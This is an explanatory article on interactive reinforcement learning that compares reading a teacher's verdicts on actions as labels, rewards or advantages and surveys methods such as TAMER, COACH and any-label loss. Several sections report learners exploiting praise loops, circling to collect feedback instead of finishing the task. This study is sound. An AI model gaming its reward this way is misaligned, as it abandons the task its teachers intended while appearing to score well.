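# Critique of individual actions as supervised labels in interactive reinforcement learning

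## What a teacher's verdict on an action can mean

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a numerical score, and the agent changes its behaviour to score higher. In interactive reinforcement learning, a teacher, usually a person but sometimes a stronger model, also watches the agent and judges its individual actions, marking them good or bad or naming a better one. The system's designer can count these judgements as part of the score, or treat them as supervised labels and train the agent to agree with them, much as an image classifier is trained to match the label "cat" on a photograph. This choice can determine whether the agent ever completes its task, even when the teacher's judgements are the same.

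### Terms

A state is the situation the learner is in, and an action is something it can do there. A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the learner takes action a in state s. After each action, the learner receives a numerical reward from the environment. In reward-based learning, the learner tries to maximise total reward, the sum of all rewards still to come, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 once for every step of delay. A higher γ gives later rewards more weight, from none at γ = 0 to the same weight as the immediate reward at γ = 1.

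*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines two standard quantities based on this sum. The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward the learner can expect from s if it follows its current policy. The value of an action, Q(s,a), is the total it can expect if it takes action a in s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage of an action is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the learner picks each action, the advantage measures how much better an action is than the learner's average behavior in that state.

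Label-based learning trains the policy with a supervised loss, which measures how far the policy disagrees with the teacher's labels. The usual choice is −log π(a\*|s), where a\* is the action the teacher calls right in state s. The loss is zero when the policy is certain to take a\*, and it grows as the probability of a\* falls. Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, in small steps that reduce the loss.

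### One remark, three readings

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction with three exits. The left exit leads to a long detour, the middle exit to a shorter one, and the right exit directly to the destination. The values of taking these exits are 2, 6 and 10, respectively. The robot takes the middle exit, and its teacher says "that was wrong". *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) distinguishes three ways algorithms have interpreted such feedback.

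On the label reading, the remark states a fact about the junction: going straight is not what the teacher wants there. The fact holds whatever the robot usually does. (Policy shaping, which treats each remark as uncertain evidence about the right action, belongs here too.)

If the remark is read as a reward, it has a value of, say, −1. Going straight is then a bad idea only if the feedback that follows it adds up to less than the feedback that would follow the other exits. If the teacher gives a lot of praise in the middle corridor, going straight is worthwhile despite the −1.

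On the advantage reading, the teacher is comparing the action with what the robot usually does. Early in training the robot might turn left 80% of the time and take each of the other exits 10% of the time. The value of the junction is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 3.2, and going straight has an advantage of +2.8, so a teacher who reports advantages would praise it. Later the robot turns right 80% of the time and takes each of the other exits 10% of the time. The value of the junction is then 8.8, and going straight has an advantage of −2.8, so the same teacher would now say "that was wrong".

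The three readings give these updates:

```
label       θ ← θ + α ·   1    · ∇ log π(a*|s)
reward      θ ← θ + α · A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s)
advantage   θ ← θ + α ·   f    · ∇ log π(a|s)
```

Here α is a step size, and ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that increases an action's log-probability fastest. The label update raises the probability of the action the teacher calls right, always with weight one. If the teacher says only "wrong", no right action is given, and the simplest substitute is to lower the probability of the marked action. The other two updates act on the action the learner took. In the reward update, which is the ordinary policy gradient, the learner estimates the advantage from all the feedback that comes later. The advantage update uses the teacher's number, f, in place of that estimate.

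MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, derived the advantage update from the policy gradient. The gradient stays correct on average if f equals the advantage in expectation, so a teacher who reports advantages can replace the estimator the learner would otherwise have to build. Under that assumption, their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), converges to a local optimum. The assumption is demanding because the teacher has to know the learner's policy but can only infer it by watching.

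For a single "good" on the right action, the label update and the advantage update with f = +1 are the same step. But a label remains true as the learner improves, so the learner can store it and train on it again a thousand steps later, whereas a report of advantage becomes outdated. Early praise for going straight at the junction was accurate when the teacher gave it, but a learner that stored it as a label would keep training towards a detour.

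### How praise can teach a learner to circle

The robot is now at a junction near its charging dock. It can step into a corridor, and from there it can either enter the dock, which ends the run, or back out to the junction. The teacher says "good" (+1) for each of the two forward steps and says nothing (0) when the robot backs out. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

From the junction, the robot collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by driving to the dock. If it instead steps into the corridor, backs out and repeats this forever, it collects 1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.656 + …, or about 5.26. Once in the corridor, it can collect 1 by docking or 4.74 by backing out and continuing the loop, so a learner that maximises total praise never docks. A mild scolding of −0.5 for each retreat reduces the loop's value to 2.89, which is still more than the direct route, but a scolding of −1 makes the direct route better. The teacher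 could instead give more praise for docking, but it would have to exceed 4.74, and at γ = 0.99 it would have to be almost 50.

The same praise cannot produce this behaviour when it enters a supervised loss. The loss for the corridor, −log π(dock|corridor), is smallest when the robot always docks. Praise at the junction sits in a separate term, and no amount of it favours backing out, because the loss does not add up praise from later steps. This protection depends on the teacher marking the right actions. A teacher who says "good" whenever the robot is in a pleasing place, whichever way it is heading, labels both directions as good.

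Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, measured how often real teachers set this trap. They first took models of the feedback that 19 people had given in mountain car, a task in which an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill, and trained learners to maximise each model's output at various discount factors. All 19 learners ended with the worst possible score at γ = 1, and 18 did at γ = 0.99. However, the teachers had originally taught a learner that maximised only immediate feedback, and they might have taught a far-sighted one differently. A live experiment in a small maze addressed this objection by having each of 42 teachers train a learner whose discount factor stayed fixed from the start. Success again fell as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of the teachers created at least one loop with positive total feedback. The groups were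 small, with seven to ten people each, but the difference between γ = 0 and γ = 1 was far too large to attribute to chance.

### What the reward reading can do, and how TAMER tames it

Reading a teacher's feedback as reward has an advantage, because the feedback can then count for an action's consequences. A teacher who gives −1 for every step and 0 for reaching the goal has described the task itself, so the learner can find a route the teacher never thought of, or a new route when the old one closes. A robot that has only the label "turn right" has no way to find another route if a locked door blocks the right-hand exit. Knox and Stone make this case in the same 2014 article, and they note that a teacher whose feedback counts only for the immediate step has to micromanage.

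They also found a setting in which far-sighted learning from praise works. In the dock example, the loop has the higher return because docking ends the praise. If the robot instead returns to the junction after docking and training continues, the direct route collects +1 on every step, for a total of 10, compared with 5.26 for the loop. When the maze experiment ran in this continuing form, learners at γ = 0.99 did well, and further tests suggested that they had learned the goal's location as well as the steps towards it. This success relied on a learner that could recompute the value of all 30 states many times between steps. Performance dropped again when updates were concentrated near the learner's current position, as they are in many practical algorithms.

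An earlier remedy uses the teacher's numerical feedback without summing it over future steps. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER learner fits a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the teacher's feedback for each action in each state, and corrects the model when the actual feedback differs. It takes the action with the highest predicted feedback for the current step alone, which amounts to setting γ = 0. It doesn't update the model when the teacher is silent, since the teacher may have stopped paying attention. When actions come faster than people can react, the learner spreads each piece of feedback over the actions taken in the preceding fraction of a second. In the corridor example, a learner next to the dock predicts feedback of 1 for docking and 0 for the alternative,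 so it docks.

The justification is that an attentive teacher has already thought about an action's consequences before judging it, so the learner doesn't need to consider them again. TAMER learned very quickly. Nine people taught it to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines on average, when other methods had barely begun to learn. After thousands of games, though, the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In mountain car, TAMER trained by 19 teachers beat a standard reinforcement learner in the early episodes, but a version of that learner tuned for longer training then caught up.

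Knox and Stone called the teacher's signal in TAMER a direct label on recent behaviour, and fitting Ĥ to it is supervised learning. But the target is the size of the praise, whereas a label on the policy would specify only the right action. As a result, praise can make an action less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball, using bursts of rapid praise, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The teacher then praised it once, and it drove off. The single "good" was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted feedback for staying below the prediction for driving. Under the label and advantage updates, praise for an action always makes that action more likely.

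### What teachers appear to mean

This leaves open which reading fits the people who give the feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The teachers could use the mouse to send any value from −1 to 1, and could click on an object to show that the message was about it. The learner treated every message as reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.75. On average 69.8% of the rewards were positive, and most teachers gave more praise than criticism even in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was doing little right.

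The instructions described object clicks as feedback, yet 15 of the 18 teachers used them to reward an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf. No completed step could have deserved that reward. The teachers were telling Sophie what to pick up next, but the algorithm could not interpret the reward as guidance. All but one of the teachers still got the cake baked, so a reward-based learner with a fairly short horizon can evidently tolerate a good deal of misinterpreted feedback.

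*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) used praise loops for a sharper test of whether teachers are setting incentives or signalling which actions are correct. A teacher who designs incentives for a reward-maximiser should avoid such loops, or remove them once the learner exploits them, whereas a teacher who is signalling correctness has no reason to do so. Participants trained virtual dogs to follow a garden path into a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated moves on a scale from a mild electric shock to a few treats, and 36 of them produced at least one loop with a positive total. Loops that mixed scolding and praise counted only if the teacher's own answers implied that a dog would find them worthwhile. A replication with 80 people found no difference between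 a scale of purely physical rewards and punishments and a purely verbal one.

In another experiment, 180 people trained six kinds of learner live over ten simulated days. Four kinds maximised reward, and the other two used Bayes' rule to infer which policy the teacher had in mind. Teachers got all six to stay on the path, but only the inferring learners came to complete the task at all consistently. The reward-maximisers tended to linger on the path and collect praise, and their teachers did not cut the praise for intermediate steps any more than the other teachers did. People may have intended to set incentives and done it badly, which the experiment does not fully exclude. This matters little to the designer of a learner, since the feedback has the same defects as reward either way. The experiments in *Punishment* also fit the communicative account, because people expected a punishment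 that carries a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that does harm.

The results give weaker support for interpreting feedback as labels than they first appear to. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 teachers by their pattern of feedback, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as a labeller would. Another 16 rewarded any step onto a path tile, including steps in the wrong direction, so their feedback, taken as labels, marks moves in both directions as correct.

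A teacher's verdicts also depend on the learner's past behavior. MacGlashan and colleagues had online participants watch a virtual dog walk to a goal three times and respond to every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two walks, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it always took the passable route, which avoided the forbidden area but was longer than necessary. The first step of that walk received a mean response of +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been passable and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. A fixed label for that step in that place cannot represent how the response changed with the dog's earlier behavior.

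The advantage reading does not fit these numbers exactly either. If a dog always takes the passable route, taking it again has an advantage of zero by definition, but the teachers in that group gave it a clearly negative score. They seem to have judged the step partly against the dog's past behaviour and partly against the route they wanted. There is also less evidence for COACH than for the feedback study. A robot trained with COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but the only teacher was one of the algorithm's inventors.

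### Marks, corrections and demonstrations

Teachers also differ in how much they convey. Najar and Chetouani distinguish demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task, from advice, which the teacher gives without performing it. A demonstration at the junction is a recording of the teacher taking the right-hand exit and driving on to the destination. Behaviour cloning is supervised learning of the teacher's actions in the states the teacher visited. Welte and Rayyes (2025) explain in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* that it suffers because those states differ from the ones the learner meets when it acts for itself, which is why interactive methods such as DAgger have the teacher label states that the learner reaches.

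With a corrective label, the teacher names a better action after the learner has acted, as in "you should have turned right". This gives the supervised loss a complete target for that state. The teacher has to know the right action but doesn't have to be able to drive. A critique label only marks the action as good or bad. It requires the least of the teacher, who may be able to see that a move was poor without knowing the best one. A "good" label supplies a target, as a correction does, but a "bad" label at a junction with three exits leaves two possibilities, and the learner has to find out some other way which one to take.

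## Good and bad marks on some of the actions

Critique labels usually cover only a small part of what the learner does. Judah, Roy and colleagues (2010) built a training system around such labels in *Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice*. A teacher scrolls back and forth through a recorded battle from a strategy game and can mark any action in any state as good or bad. Each of the learner's five units picks one of ten targets at every decision, so even a short battle contains more choices than a teacher would want to judge. The researchers later reused the marks of four teachers in simulations, and those teachers had made 36, 91, 115 and 33 marks.

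For each state, c₊ is the set of actions the teacher marked good, and c₋ is the set marked bad. In many states, one or both sets are empty. When the teacher does stop to mark a state, they often mark the learner's action bad and perhaps one alternative good. The unmarked actions may be good or bad, and the teacher may never have thought about them. Several actions may also be equally good, so marking one good does not mean the teacher has rejected the others.

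### Why the obvious losses fail

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a junction with four exits. It turns left with probability 0.4, goes straight with probability 0.3, turns right with probability 0.2 and turns back with probability 0.1. Going straight and turning right are equally quick. The teacher marks left as bad and right as good, and leaves the other two exits unmarked.

The simplest loss treats the marked good action as the only good one and minimises −log π(right), so it penalises going straight on as much as going left. This does little harm if the robot learns each junction separately, because it still learns to turn right, which is a good action. But most policies share parameters across states. Judah and colleagues' policy, for example, scored every action using the same 27 features, such as the target's health. If the teacher marks "right" at this junction and "straight on"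 at a very similar one, the loss trains a learner with shared parameters to act differently at the two junctions, even though no difference between them justifies it.

An experiment with the game Pac-Man suggests that marks help a learner less when they treat every departure from one winning policy as bad. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015), 26 people judged the moves in videos of the game. A program judged the same moves by comparing them with a single winning policy. Over its training, a learner that used the people's marks averaged 462 points per game on one board and 413 on another. With the program's marks it averaged 444 and 372, and with no teacher 426 and 354. The researchers inspected the program's marks and found that it had marked moves as bad when they belonged to other ways of winning. The program also gave no mark for moves it had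 not encountered in its own training, so a difference in the number of marks may explain part of the gap.

Another shortcut is to drop the bad marks and train on the good ones. Any state with only a bad mark then contributes nothing. Good marks alone can also leave open which actions are unacceptable. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which every question has two possible answers, A and B. Under one hypothesis only A is ever correct, and under the other both are. If the first hypothesis is true, a competent teacher always demonstrates A. Any number of these demonstrations fits both hypotheses, whereas a single bad mark on B would rule out the second. Without that mark, a learner that maximises likelihood over all the policies these hypotheses allow may answer B to a new question.

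Joshi and colleagues also give a remedy that needs no bad marks, but the learner must do more than fit the good ones, and it must have a limited list of candidate rules for what counts as correct. The learner gives each rule a weight and chooses the answer whose accepting rules have the greatest total weight. After seeing the teacher's answer, it discards the rules that reject that answer and doubles the weight of those that accept it but reject the learner's own. The total weight never rises, while the weight of the true rule doubles with every mistake, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate rules. In the example, it always answers A, which both candidate rules accept.

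There is also evidence that negative examples help in practice. In *RIFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on their own answers to mathematics problems, marking each answer right or wrong by its final result. Across six main comparisons, using both right and wrong answers raised average accuracy by roughly 2 to 11 percentage points over a method that discarded the wrong ones. The discarding method ran at five times the learning rate, so the gain may not come entirely from the wrong answers. The marks were also far more complete than a human teacher's, since every sampled answer received one.

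Sarangi and Sinha (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, asked when this kind of gain is guaranteed. They analysed a loss that raises the probability of successful actions and also requires each successful action to be more probable than a failed one by a chosen margin. For tasks with a single decision, the combined loss does at least as well as training on successes alone if the margin and the weight on successes are large enough. It does better when some successful actions succeed more often than others. With a small margin it can do worse. Sarangi and Sinha also constructed a multi-step task in which training on successes alone does better at every finite setting. Their marks come from the outcomes of whole attempts, so a good step in a failed attempt counts as a failure. A teacher who judges single actions can avoid this problem.

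### The bad mark that never stops pushing

If bad marks are worth keeping, the natural way to use them seems to be to reverse the sign of the usual loss and minimise +log π, which has no lower bound. As the probability π of the bad action falls from 0.4 to 0.01 to 0.0001, the loss falls from −0.9 to −4.6 to −9.2.

This matters because training minimises the total loss over all the marks. Cutting the probability of a bad action from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 makes no practical difference to behaviour, but it lowers the total by 9.2, enough to offset a fall in the probability of a good action in another state from 0.5 to 0.00005. *Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that if a loss is never negative and can grow without limit, a negative weight on any example makes the total unbounded below. In the paper's experiments with negative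 weights, the training loss fell below zero and kept falling.

The size of the push away from a bad action depends on how it is measured. Liu and colleagues use the slope of the loss with respect to the action's probability, π. This slope is proportional to 1/π, so it grows without bound as the learner avoids the action. However, a typical policy computes a score for each action and makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the score. The slope of log π with respect to the score is 1 − π, which stays bounded and approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the score down long after the action's probability has become negligible. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) shows that the scores can then diverge, with the probability of at least one action approaching zero.

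A penalty with a floor avoids this. Liu and colleagues replace log π with π for wrong answers, so the penalty cannot fall below zero. Sarangi and Sinha's loss stops pushing a pair of actions apart once the margin is reached. But a margin requires both a good and a bad action, and many marked states have only one.

### Learning to choose any acceptable action

Judah and colleagues start from what the teacher would say if asked about every action. For each state s, they suppose that there is a set O(s) of actions that the teacher considers equally good, and better than all the others. O(s) describes the teacher's opinion, so it may differ between teachers and need not contain the actions that are truly best. If the learner knew this set, it would only have to choose something in it. The probability that it does so is

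```
π(O(s)|s) = sum of π(a|s) over the actions a in O(s)
```

Any-label learning maximises the product of these probabilities over the labelled states. The product doesn't depend on how the learner divides its choices among the acceptable actions in each state. At the junction, O(s) contains straight on and right, so the robot's probability of choosing an acceptable action is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. It would be 1 if the robot always went straight on.

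The marks only hint at O(s), so Judah and colleagues add a user model, which gives the probability that each action belongs to the set:

- 1 − ε₊ for an action marked good, where ε₊ is the rate at which good marks are wrong;
- ε₋ for an action marked bad, where ε₋ is the rate at which bad marks are wrong;
- δ for an action with no mark.

The learner then averages the any-label likelihood over all the sets that O(s) might be. With ten actions there are 1,024 possible sets, but there is no need to list them. An action adds its probability π(a|s) to the likelihood when it belongs to O(s) and adds nothing otherwise. On average, therefore, it adds π(a|s) multiplied by its chance of belonging. Writing π(c₊) and π(c₋) for the learner's total probability on the actions marked good and bad, the average is

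```
(1−ε₊)·π(c₊) + ε₋·π(c₋) + δ·[1 − π(c₊) − π(c₋)]

   = δ + (1−ε₊−δ)·π(c₊) + (ε₋−δ)·π(c₋)
```

The last term of the first line covers the unmarked actions, which have whatever probability the marked ones leave over. The second line collects the terms. The loss for the state is minus the logarithm of this quantity, and the total loss is the sum over states:

```
L = −Σ log[ δ + (1−ε₊−δ)·π(c₊) + (ε₋−δ)·π(c₋) ]
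```

Judah and colleagues assume that each action belongs to O(s) independently of the others, but the formula holds without this assumption. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the actions tend to be good or bad together.

In their experiments they set both noise rates to zero and δ to 0.5, which reduces the loss to

```
L = −Σ log[ 1 + π(c₊) − π(c₋) ] + constant
```

The article prints this version without the minus sign, which would reward the learner for choosing the actions marked bad. The general formula in the same article has the correct sign.

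### The loss at the junction

With both marks in place, the robot's expected likelihood is 0.5 × (1 + 0.2 − 0.4) = 0.4. Adding up the exits gives the same answer, because left contributes nothing, right contributes its full 0.2, and the two unmarked exits contribute half of their combined 0.4. If right is treated as the only good exit, the likelihood is 0.2. When the robot shifts 0.2 of its probability from left to straight on, the expected likelihood rises to 0.5, but the likelihood that counts only right stays at 0.2, so a loss based on it does not reward the improvement.

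If the teacher marks left as bad and gives no other marks, the likelihood is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. Minimising the loss moves the probability of left towards zero, where the likelihood reaches its maximum of 0.5. The loss therefore has a lower bound, unlike +log π. Its slope with respect to the score for left is π(left), so the updates shrink as the robot becomes less likely to turn left.

The loss still prefers a marked good action to an equally good unmarked one, because it treats the first as certainly good and the second as good only with probability δ. A robot that could fit every junction separately would therefore learn to always turn right. But ignoring a good mark adds at most log 2 (about 0.69) to the loss when δ is 0.5, whereas −log π(right) grows without limit as π(right) approaches 0. A learner with shared parameters can therefore ignore a good mark when following it would make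 its policy worse in many other states.

The drawback is that a learner that almost never takes a good action will be slow to learn from a teacher who marks it as good. If the robot turns right only 1% of the time and turning right is the only marked action, the gradient on the score for turning right is about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the ordinary loss.

A noise rate above zero limits the damage from a wrong mark. Suppose that left was a good exit and the teacher marked it bad by mistake, while the rest of the evidence favours turning left. With ε₋ = 0, turning left 99% of the time gives a likelihood of 0.005 and a loss of 5.3, and the loss grows without limit as the robot becomes more certain. With ε₋ = 0.2, the likelihood is 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.203, and the loss is 1.6 and can hardly rise further. A higher noise rate also weakens correct marks. At ε₋ = 0.5 the mark has no effect,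 because it makes the action no less likely to be good than an unmarked one. Since Judah and colleagues ran their experiments with both rates at zero, their results do not show how well this protection works with real teachers.

### Neighbouring problems with similar names

Several other kinds of supervised learning attach a set of labels to each example, and their names are easy to confuse. In multi-label learning, all the labels are correct and the learner must output all of them, as when a photograph shows both a dog and a beach. A robot has to take one exit, so a policy that always goes straight on would fail as a multi-label classifier but succeed as an any-label one.

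In ambiguous-label learning, each example comes with a set of labels, and the learner does not know which one is correct. Jin and Ghahramani (2002), in *Learning with Multiple Labels*, give the example of an image with a set of associated words. Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, define the set as the true label plus one or more distractors, and list "partial label problem" among the names for this task. Critique labels are partial in a different sense, because the teacher has left out some acceptable actions. Any action in O(s) is correct, while a label chosen from an ambiguous set may be wrong. Joshi and colleagues study a problem with the same goal as any-label learning, but their learner sees only one correct answer to each question instead of the whole set.

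### What the user model leaves out

The loss sums over states as if each provided independent evidence, but teachers' errors are unlikely to be independent. Cederborg and colleagues, whose algorithm makes a similar assumption about repeated marks, note that a person who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. A mistaken belief can also affect many states at once, as with the teachers in the study by Ho and colleagues who rewarded steps in the wrong direction along the path. If such a teacher marks fifty similar states, the loss counts the same misconception fifty times, and a noise rate that assumes independent errors will not correct this.

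Whether an action is acceptable can also depend on the action chosen in an earlier state. A robot may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, so both first moves are acceptable, but switching sides halfway is not. If the state does not record which side the robot has chosen, O(s) cannot represent this dependence.

The fixed δ is another simplification, because it gives every unmarked action in every state the same chance of being acceptable. In the strategy game, a unit's ten possible targets included the units on its own side, so δ = 0.5 was probably too high. Pac-Man has states where only one move escapes the ghost and others where several moves are fine, and no single value suits both. The choice of δ matters most for good marks. At the junction, lowering δ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the expected likelihood from 0.4 to 0.24 and raises the maximum loss for ignoring a good mark from 0.69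 to 2.3. At δ = 0, with no noise, the loss again treats the good marks as complete. For a state with only a bad mark and ε₋ = 0, δ multiplies the likelihood by a constant, so it has no effect on training.

### What silence means

A state with no marks has a likelihood of δ whatever the learner does there, so it has no effect on training. This makes sense if the teacher never looked at the state. But if the teacher watched the learner act and left the action unmarked, the lack of a mark may also reflect a judgement.

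Cederborg and colleagues tested this with their Pac-Man teachers, who were silent about 30% of the time. Each teacher first judged two videos with no instruction about silence, then judged mirrored copies, in which the moves were equivalent but looked new. This time, the researchers told half of the teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They then trained learners that interpreted silence in different ways.

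Reading silence as "good" gave the best results, even with teachers who had been told that silence meant disapproval. The instructions also affected the scores. Marks given under the open instructions produced average scores of 462 and 413 on the two boards. Marks from teachers told that silence meant disapproval did nearly as well, at 459 and 410, while marks from teachers told that silence meant approval produced 447 and 371. This last group had been asked to press "correct" only when sure that a move was the best one, which may have removed useful marks on moves that were merely good.

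It doesn't follow that people generally mean "good" when they say nothing. The researchers also trained learners on invented labels, and the one trained with every move in the videos marked good did better than the one trained with every move marked bad. The moves came from the experimenters, who won some of their games, whereas random play almost always loses. An unmarked move was therefore fairly sensible, whatever the teacher thought of it. A new learner's own moves would be much worse, and treating silence about them as approval could reinforce its mistakes.

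The user model could account for silence by giving watched but unmarked actions their own probability instead of δ. If that probability were 0.7 and the teacher watched the robot turn left without comment, the likelihood at the junction would be 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58, and training would make left slightly more likely. The right value would depend on the teacher and on how good the learner already is. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that a learner might work out what each teacher's silence means.

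### Marks that reweight demonstrations

If the bad mark on left is the only one at the junction, Judah and colleagues' loss function moves probability from left mainly to the exits the robot already favours. Straight on therefore gains more than right, and right gains more than turning back, unless practice or other marks change this.

An earlier method uses demonstrations to determine what the learner does in place of a bad action. In *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2007), the teacher first demonstrates the task, and the learner stores the states and actions. When the learner acts for itself, it finds the stored state most similar to its current one and copies the action. The teacher watches and flags the stretches that went badly. Each flag reduces the influence of the stored examples that the learner copied there, so next time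 it is more likely to copy a different example from a similar state.

Critique improved both how often a simulated robot intercepted a ball and how efficiently it moved. Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009), in *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, call the method Binary Critiquing and report that the learner came to exceed its teacher on both measures. It can do so because bad marks reduce the influence of the weaker parts of the demonstrations, so the learner relies more on the rest. But bad marks cannot produce an action that no demonstration contains. If all the stored examples near a state are poor, more bad marks will only move the learner from one poor action to another.

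## Corrections that name a better action or direction

Unlike a bad mark, a corrective label can name an action that the learner has never tried and that no demonstration contains. How useful the label is depends on how many actions are available and whether the teacher knows which one is better.

### Counting the verdicts

A unit in Judah and colleagues' strategy game had ten possible targets. Suppose only one is right. A teacher can identify it with one label by naming it. If the teacher says only "right" or "wrong", each "wrong" rules out one target, and a learner that tries the targets in random order needs 5.5 verdicts on average to find the right one. Naming the target provides log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while a verdict on the first guess provides 0.47 bits on average. The gap narrows when several actions are acceptable. With three good targets out of ten, the learner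 finds one after 2.75 verdicts on average.

*The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification* (Daniely and Halbertal, 2013) bounds how many more mistakes bandit feedback causes for learners that can generalise from one example to another. Bandit feedback tells the learner only whether its choice was correct, instead of showing it the correct label. The learner picks one of k labels for each example in a sequence that may be as unhelpful as possible. If some rule in a known class fits every example, bandit feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8k·log k. For some classes it multiplies them by at least (k−1)/2, a figure that comes from a class containing every possible rule, where nothing learned from one example helps with another. With ten labels, or actions, this lower figure is 4.5, which is the 5.5 verdicts above minus the final "right".

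The upper bound for ten actions is about 184, far above the lower bound. *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2024) closed most of this gap for problems with one correct label per example. It proved that withholding the correct label multiplies mistakes by a factor at most proportional to k, the number of actions, if the learner may choose at random. Earlier work had shown that a deterministic learner sometimes incurs an extra factor of log k. When no rule fits all the examples, Daniely and Halbertal found a smaller factor, about √k, for the mistakes the learner makes beyond those of the best rule.

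Right-or-wrong feedback therefore slows the learner down, but it need not limit what the learner can eventually learn. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that, with a finite number of labels, any class that can be learned from complete sets of correct answers can also be learned from right-or-wrong feedback. The delay also shrinks as the learner improves, because a learner that already picks the right action nine times in ten gains little from being told which action is right.

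### When actions are numbers

A robot's action is often a number, such as a steering angle or a speed. If a teacher only calls one angle wrong, the robot learns almost nothing about the others. Few teachers could name the right angle to the degree, but teachers can usually say whether it should be larger or smaller. If a steering wheel has 1,000 settings, a learner that halves the remaining range after each "more" or "less" needs at most ten tries, while trying settings in random order takes about 500 on average.

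Argall, Browning and Veloso, who developed Binary Critiquing, also built a method for this kind of advice. It uses advice operators, which Najar and Chetouani define as numerical operations on state-action pairs. After a run, the teacher applies an operator from a prepared list, such as one that slows the robot down, to part of the recording. The operator computes the altered actions, which become new training data, so the teacher never has to give a number.

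COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), which Carlos Celemin and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar proposed in 2015, takes relative corrections while the learner is acting. It is unrelated to MacGlashan and colleagues' COACH, which treats feedback as an advantage. Both methods have neural-network versions called Deep COACH. In the rest of this section, COACH refers to the corrective method.

### How COACH sets the size of a correction

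The difficulty with a direction is that it leaves out the distance. COACH estimates the distance from the teacher's recent corrections in the same part of the state space. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the algorithm for a policy that computes its action as a weighted sum of state features, P(s) = θ·φ(s):

1. The learner takes the action P(s).
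2. The teacher may send a signal h, which is +1 for "more" or −1 for "less". Without a signal, nothing changes.
3. The learner assumes that its action was off by h·e, where e is a constant that the designer chooses in advance.
4. A second model, H(s) = ψ·φ(s), predicts the teacher's advice in state s. The learner corrects it with ψ ← ψ + β·(h − H(s))·φ(s), where β is a learning rate.
5. The learner computes a step size α = |H(s)| + c, where c is a small constant, and updates the policy with θ ← θ + α·h·e·φ(s).

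The last step is supervised learning with an invented label, which is a target at a distance e from the learner's action in the direction the teacher indicated. The update reduces the squared error between the action and this target.

Suppose the delivery robot steers at 0° on a bend, but the teacher wants 20° and will accept anything within half a degree of that. Let e = 10°, β = 0.1 and c = 0.05, and let the state have a single feature with value 1.

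| Correction | h | H(s) | Step | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0.10 | +1.5° | 1.5° |
| 2 | +1 | 0.19 | +2.4° | 3.9° |
| 3 | +1 | 0.27 | +3.2° | 7.1° |
| 4 | +1 | 0.34 | +3.9° | 11.0° |
| 5 | +1 | 0.41 | +4.6° | 15.6° |
| 6 | +1 | 0.47 | +5.2° | 20.8° |
| 7 | −1 | 0.32 | −3.7° | 17.1° |
| 8 | +1 | 0.39 | +4.4° | 21.5° |
| 9 | −1 | 0.25 | −3.0° | 18.5° |
| 10 | +1 | 0.33 | +3.8° | 22.3° |
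| 11 | −1 | 0.19 | −2.4° | 19.8° |

While the teacher keeps asking for more, H(s) rises towards 1 and each step is longer than the last. Once the robot overshoots, the signs of the corrections alternate, H(s) falls back towards zero, and the steps get shorter in each direction. If the alternation went on, H(s) would swing between about +0.05 and −0.05, with steps of about 1°. The constant c ensures that a correction still has an effect when H(s) is near zero. A higher β makes the early steps larger, but also the final ones. At β = 0.5, the first correction moves the wheel by 5.5°, and under steady alternation the steps settle at 3.8°.

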